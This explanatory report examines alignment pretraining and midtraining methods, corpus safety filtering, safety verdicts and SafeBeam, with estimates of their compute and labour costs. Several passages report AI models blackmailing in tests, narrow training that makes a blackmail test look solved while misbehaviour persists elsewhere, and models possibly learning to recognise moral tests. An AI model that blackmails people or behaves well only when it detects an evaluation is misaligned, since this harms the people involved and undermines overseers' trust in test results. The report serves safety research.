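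Fine-tuning on conversations that gave good advice about ethical dilemmas cut Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate from 22% to about 1%. The documents used roughly a hundred times as many tokens and still left a blackmail rate of 19% or more. These results aren't directly comparable, because Sonnet 4 had already been through safety training and its average covered two tests besides blackmail. But they are another reason to improve the conversations first.

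The quality of those conversations depended on Claude rereading each draft answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewriting it. Without this revision, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no such training. DeepMind's team likewise advises developers on a budget to save their best model for criticising and rewriting.

The documents did teach facts better. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same material into questions and answers, the model remembered the constitution less well. They suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas training an assistant to recite new facts in chats may also teach it to make things up.

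The experiment in which the documents' benefit lasted through reinforcement learning compared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and another was also trained on the constitution documents. The other two combined the documents with better fine-tuning data, which was about harmlessness for one version and Claude's values for the other.

A fifth version, with the better data and no documents, would have shown how much the documents still add once a developer has improved the fine-tuning. Without it, the experiment can't show whether documents reduce the amount of fine-tuning needed. Kutasov and colleagues also present results only on alignment and knowledge of the constitution, which don't show whether 300 million tokens of documents made Claude worse at mathematics or programming.

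Cheaper changes to later training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took existing prompts for reinforcement learning, added descriptions of tools the model did not need, and made the system prompts more varied. Misalignment then fell somewhat faster, even though the users' requests were unchanged. A developer whose safety data covers only chat could try this before generating millions of tokens of documents.

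Some inexpensive fixes, however, only appear to work. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. In situations unlike its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail test alone would have made the narrow training seem more effective than it was.

Opus 4.5 scored zero on these tests, but that result can't be attributed to the documents alone, because Anthropic had also improved its fine-tuning data, its reinforcement-learning tasks and the way it scored answers. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on smaller models and say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

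### OpenAI's control run

OpenAI kept more of the training pipeline fixed. Its three models differed only in whether they were trained on documents about aligned AI, documents about misaligned AI or neither. On tests unlike the documents, further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did. Nearly all the chat results improved during this reinforcement learning, although none of it was about safety. Some of the apparent improvement from the documents may also come from models getting better at recognising moral tests after training on thousands of accounts of AI facing them. OpenAI did not check for this. DeepMind tries to limit the problem in its auditing test by checking that the scenarios seem realistic.

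OpenAI and Anthropic used different documents, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI used fictional dilemmas written for another team's multiple-choice test, while Anthropic wrote about Claude's own principles and revised its documents repeatedly. A developer may have to pay for that extra work to get a lasting benefit, but nobody has tested both sets of documents on the same model.

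### What companies disclose about their released models

System cards give much less detail. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic attributes the models' alignment with the constitution to "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, which may or may not include training on midtraining documents. The constitution is a little more specific. In it, Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic aims to stabilise Claude's character "via training on documents like this one". An outsider could not estimate what the documents cost from either statement.

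The same system card shows how a company could measure part of the alignment tax. Anthropic keeps versions of its models without harmlessness training, and used an early one for some of its biological and chemical weapons tests. It expected that version to have broadly the same dangerous capabilities as the finished Mythos 5 but didn't compare them directly. Running both through a full set of general tests would give some idea of how much capability is lost to harmlessness training, provided the two versions were otherwise alike. Measuring the effect of midtraining documents would require another model trained without them and given the same post-training, which would be expensive for a model the company doesn't plan to sell.

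Companies also choose what to publish. DeepMind and OpenAI deserve credit for reporting failures, but other failed projects may go unpublished, which would make alignment pretraining look easier than it is. Secrecy can also hide successes. Baines and colleagues based their experiments on public descriptions and expect the leading developers to have better methods, so their disappointing results may be weak evidence about what works inside those companies.

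## Estimates of the compute, data and labour that alignment pretraining adds

Companies rarely say what alignment pretraining costs them, but research papers give enough figures for rough estimates. Adding documents about well-behaved AI after midtraining increases the compute for a training run by about 1%. Scoring and rewriting a web corpus for a small model can take more compute than training the model. Even the least compute-intensive of these methods uses more compute than the same project would save by dropping all its safety fine-tuning.

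Most of the estimates below count operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter.

### Scoring the corpus

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. A scorer with $n$ parameters takes about $2nD$ to read the same tokens, so scoring adds

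$$\frac{2nD}{6ND} = \frac{n}{3N}$$

of the training compute. The amount of text cancels out, and only the sizes of the two models matter.

| Scorer | Model in training | Added compute if it scores everything |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 137% |
| 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 12% |
| 7 billion | 70 billion | 3% |

The first row is for SafeLM. Its download page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a training run of 600 billion tokens, which takes about $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Scoring that many tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes $8.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Maini and colleagues describe filtering 600 billion tokens, but each document needs scoring only once, even if the model trains on it repeatedly. If the corpus held 300 billion different tokens, scoring would add 69% to the training compute.

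Scoring could also take more compute than the formula gives. The scorer's instructions define all six levels of harm in several hundred words, and the scorer needs them for every page. Unless the software stores the processed instructions and reuses them, a short page takes several times as much compute to score.

Maini and colleagues could have avoided most of this overhead by using one of the small specialised classifiers they tested. It had 0.4 billion parameters and would have added about 8%, but it let more harmful text through than the pair of scorers they chose.

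The second row of the table covers Li and colleagues, whose 0.6-billion-parameter classifier scored every segment of their 100 billion tokens for safety. Sam and colleagues needed roughly 5,000 GPU-hours to train a model of this size on 600 billion tokens, so training one on 100 billion would take about 830 GPU-hours. Scoring 100 billion tokens should then take about 100 GPU-hours.

Li and colleagues report about 3,200 GPU-hours for processing 100 billion tokens, nearly four times the estimate for training. That figure seems to include the optional hints, which came from a 20-billion-parameter model, and Li and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the verdicts. If the verdicts took a tenth of the time, they would still have used three times the GPU-hours the formula predicts. Generating many short outputs uses a GPU inefficiently, and the team needed the 3,200 hours even after making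 its software at least five times faster. The formula therefore gives something closer to a minimum than a typical figure.

### A cheaper filter

*Deep Ignorance* filtered its corpus for text on biological threats without running a classifier on most documents. It first searched for 6,178 keywords, which takes little computation and runs on ordinary processors. Only the documents with at least two keywords, about 8% of the total, went to a classifier of about 0.4 billion parameters. The whole filter, including its development, added 0.83% to the operations needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

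About two thirds of that compute was used to run a 70-billion-parameter model that prepared keywords and training examples for the classifier, and this amount doesn't grow with the corpus. Applying the finished filter added only about 0.25%. Sending every document to the classifier would have added about 1.4%, so the overhead is lower than SafeLM's mostly because the classifier is smaller and the model being trained is larger.

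The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 18% of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours used for training, and more than 20 times the filter's share of operations. At the speed the GPUs reached in training, the filter's operations would have taken about 130 GPU-hours, so the GPUs probably spent much of the time waiting for the keyword search or for data. A developer could avoid some of this idle time by renting GPUs only for the second stage, but filtering could still add more than 1% to the bill.

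(The denominator matters too. Training in *Deep Ignorance* took 8.3 operations per parameter and token instead of six, mainly because the team saved memory by repeating some calculations. If SafeLM's training did the same, the 137% would become 99%, although scoring would cost no less.)

### Rewriting 100 billion tokens

Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate about 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages. This took about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 26% of the compute used to train SafeLM. If the original pages were as long as the rewrites, processing them as input brings the total to 52%, or about 2,600 GPU-hours.

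Generation is usually less efficient than training, because the model has to write one token after another, whereas in training it processes whole passages at once. At half the efficiency, the rewriting would take 5,200 GPU-hours, slightly more than training SafeLM. The refusal dialogues and moral education texts would add to this. (The paper also mentions a synthetic dataset of 300 billion tokens. If that is the right figure, the estimate triples.)

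Buying the synthetic text would have cost more than renting GPUs to train SafeLM. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens for synthetic documents from commercial models, at a bulk discount. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $50,000. Renting the GPUs would cost about $8,750 at the $1.75 per GPU-hour that Tice and colleagues assume.

These proportions are high largely because SafeLM is small. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus, the rewriting would add about 1.3% and the scoring about 3.3%. Rewritten pages add no training compute if they replace other text, as they did in SafeLM, where the total was fixed at 600 billion tokens.

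Introducing the safety data a fifth of the way through pretraining would save about a fifth of the rewriting, or 10 of the 52 percentage points for SafeLM, but all of the scoring would still be needed.

### Adding documents early or late

Documents about well-behaved AI are much cheaper because they need neither a scorer nor changes to the rest of the corpus. Tice and colleagues put a full training run, including post-training, at about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000. The table gives estimates of what these documents add to that, assuming that every token costs the same to train on and that all the documents cost $500 per billion tokens to generate.

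| | Documents throughout | Documents after midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of documents | 5.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Generating them | $2,750 | $250 |
| Extra training tokens | 5.5 billion | 1 billion |
| Extra training | $350 | $64 |
| Total | $3,100 | $314 |
| Share of a full run | 8.9% | 0.9% |

The late version trains on a billion tokens, half of which repeat ordinary midtraining data. In this project, generating the documents cost far more than training on them, so the usual description of the method as adding 1% to the training data omits most of the cost.

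The team generated about 11 billion tokens, which would cost $5,500 at the same price, but about half of them described misaligned AI and were needed only for the experiment. The team also used several open models, so the actual cost may have differed.

For larger models, training on the documents costs more than generating them. With ten times as many parameters and the same amount of text, documents added throughout training would still cost $2,750 to generate, but training on them would cost $3,500. If the model also trains on more text, the cost depends on whether the documents have to stay at 1% of it. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity would be enough. If it is, the method would add almost nothing to the cost of the largest training runs.

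### Costs in every answer

Safety verdicts make the finished model slower and more expensive to use, but the documents don't. A verdict of "safe" consists of an opening marker, a word and a closing marker, which is three tokens if the model treats each part as one token and perhaps eight if it splits the markers. A 500-word answer is about 650 tokens and needs about six verdicts, including one on the user's request, which add 3% to 7% to the output. A 20-word answer needs two verdicts, which add about 23% to 62%.

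If the developer keeps all the original text, adding verdicts makes the corpus roughly 2% to 6% longer, so training on it takes more compute.

Placing verdicts further apart would save little and give up much of the protection. When Li and colleagues doubled the maximum spacing from 100 words to 200 in 360-million-parameter models, the success rate of one automated attack rose from 4% to 30%. For a 500-word answer, the wider spacing saves only about two verdicts. Adding verdicts only to the last part of the pretraining data, which they suggest for larger models, looks like a better way to save. If only the last tenth had verdicts, the 12% scoring overhead would fall to about 1.2%.

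SafeBeam uses far more compute. When it keeps ten partial answers and considers two continuations of each, it runs the model at least 20 times per token instead of once. Ordinary beam search with ten partial answers would take ten runs, and SafeBeam would take 100 if it considered ten continuations of each.

These costs eventually exceed the cost of training. If a method adds $x$ times the usual work to every token the model generates, the extra work equals the whole of pretraining after

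$$T = \frac{3D}{x}$$

tokens. The size of the model cancels out. SafeBeam with 20 runs per token has an $x$ of 19, so the model reaches this point after generating about a sixth as many tokens as it trained on. For SafeLM, that is about 95 billion tokens, or 146 million answers of 500 words. A service that gave a million such answers a day would get there in five months. Verdicts that add 3% have an $x$ of 0.03, and the model would have to generate 100 times as many tokens as it trained on.

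Running the candidates in parallel shortens each user's wait, but on a busy server they take up capacity that could serve other users. SafeBeam may be reasonable for a small model with few users, or for the few requests that a lightweight filter finds suspicious, but it is hard to justify for every request to a popular service.

### What developers could save on fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues' post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, which would take about 145 GPU-hours if it used the same GPU-hours per token as the rest of the run. Preference training then took five hours on six newer GPUs, or 30 GPU-hours. Safety examples made up about 7% of the fine-tuning and 10% of the preference training, so their share was roughly 13 GPU-hours, which would cost about $25.

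A developer who dropped all of it would save less than 10% of the cost of the late documents and less than 1% of the cost of those used throughout. The $25 doesn't include the cost of writing the safety conversations, which the team took from public collections. A company that pays people to write or check its own examples could save much more.

The fine-tuning runs of Sam and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues were similarly small. Large companies probably spend a much bigger share on post-training, especially on reinforcement learning for reasoning, but few publish the cost and even fewer report the safety part separately. If post-training costs 10% as much as pretraining, and a tenth of that goes on safety, a developer could save at most 1% of the cost of pretraining. Training on alignment documents throughout pretraining would use up that whole saving, even before the cost of generating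 the documents. Training on a billion tokens late in pretraining costs about 0.2%, so it would pay for itself if it replaced a fifth of the safety training. The 41 million tokens used in *Model Spec Midtraining* cost much less, and whether they save tokens overall depends mainly on how long the demonstrations are.

### What a developer pays again

Developers can reuse a corpus's scores and rewritten pages to train later models. If five models of SafeLM's size shared one set of scores, the overhead for each would fall from 137% to 27%. Maini and colleagues released their rewritten pages, refusal dialogues, moral education texts and a classifier, and Tice and colleagues released their documents. A developer who trusts this material can start with almost no preparation.

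| Cost | When the developer pays again |
|---|---|
| Scoring and rewriting pages | The corpus grows or the definition of harm changes |
| Generating documents | The intended behaviour changes |
| Training on added tokens | Every new base model |
| Safety verdicts and SafeBeam | Every answer |

Reuse is less certain for documents about a particular assistant. Documents that explain one company's principles are of little use to other companies, and that company may have to replace them when it revises its principles. General documents about honest AI should stay useful for longer.

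### Correcting a mistake

Developers often find mistakes only after post-training, when they can test the assistant properly. Suppose a team then discovers that its documents teach a bad habit, such as asking permission for routine work, and has to write a new set. At Tice and colleagues' prices, the correction costs:

- about $38,000 if the documents went in throughout, because the team has to repeat the whole run;
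- about $3,700 if they went in during midtraining, because the team can start from the saved pretrained model;
- about $600 if they went in after midtraining, half of it for repeating post-training.

A 10% chance of having to start again adds $3,800 to the expected cost of the early version, which is more than the documents themselves cost, and $60 to that of the late version. The late documents also did nearly as well after post-training, so it makes sense to try them first. A team could later repeat its best set throughout pretraining, though that set may not work the same way when added early.

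A developer can avoid a new run by training the flawed model on corrected documents. This takes no more resources than adding documents late in the original run. But the model has still learned from the old documents, and no experiment described here tests how fully the corrected documents would override them.

Mistakes in filtering are harder to patch. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning the filtered knowledge through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. This resistance is useful against an attacker, but it would also hinder a developer who had removed something by accident. A crude filter makes such accidents likely. The keywords include "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", and on a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents the keyword stage caught were real targets. The classifier corrects many of these errors, so it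 is probably worth the small amount of extra compute.

### Staff time

In a project of this size, people cost more than computers. If a week of a researcher's time costs $5,000, that is already more than the $3,100 for generating and training on Tice and colleagues' documents. Preparing the data takes much longer than a week. Maini and colleagues compared several scorers, some of which gave badly formatted answers about a quarter of the time, and went through many versions of their rewriting instructions. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents to test their keyword filter. *Deep Ignorance* could build its classifier on tens of thousands of biology papers that experts had already sorted, but a team filtering another subject might have to pay for the sorting. Google DeepMind's many staff-weeks of failed midtraining would probably have cost more than an entire training run at Tice and colleagues'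 scale.

For a commercial model, by contrast, the added compute can cost more than the labour. On a $35 million run, 1% more tokens costs $350,000, which equals 70 weeks of staff time at the same rate. A large developer can therefore afford to spend months finding a smaller set of documents that works as well, while a small team would do better to reuse published data and add it late in training.
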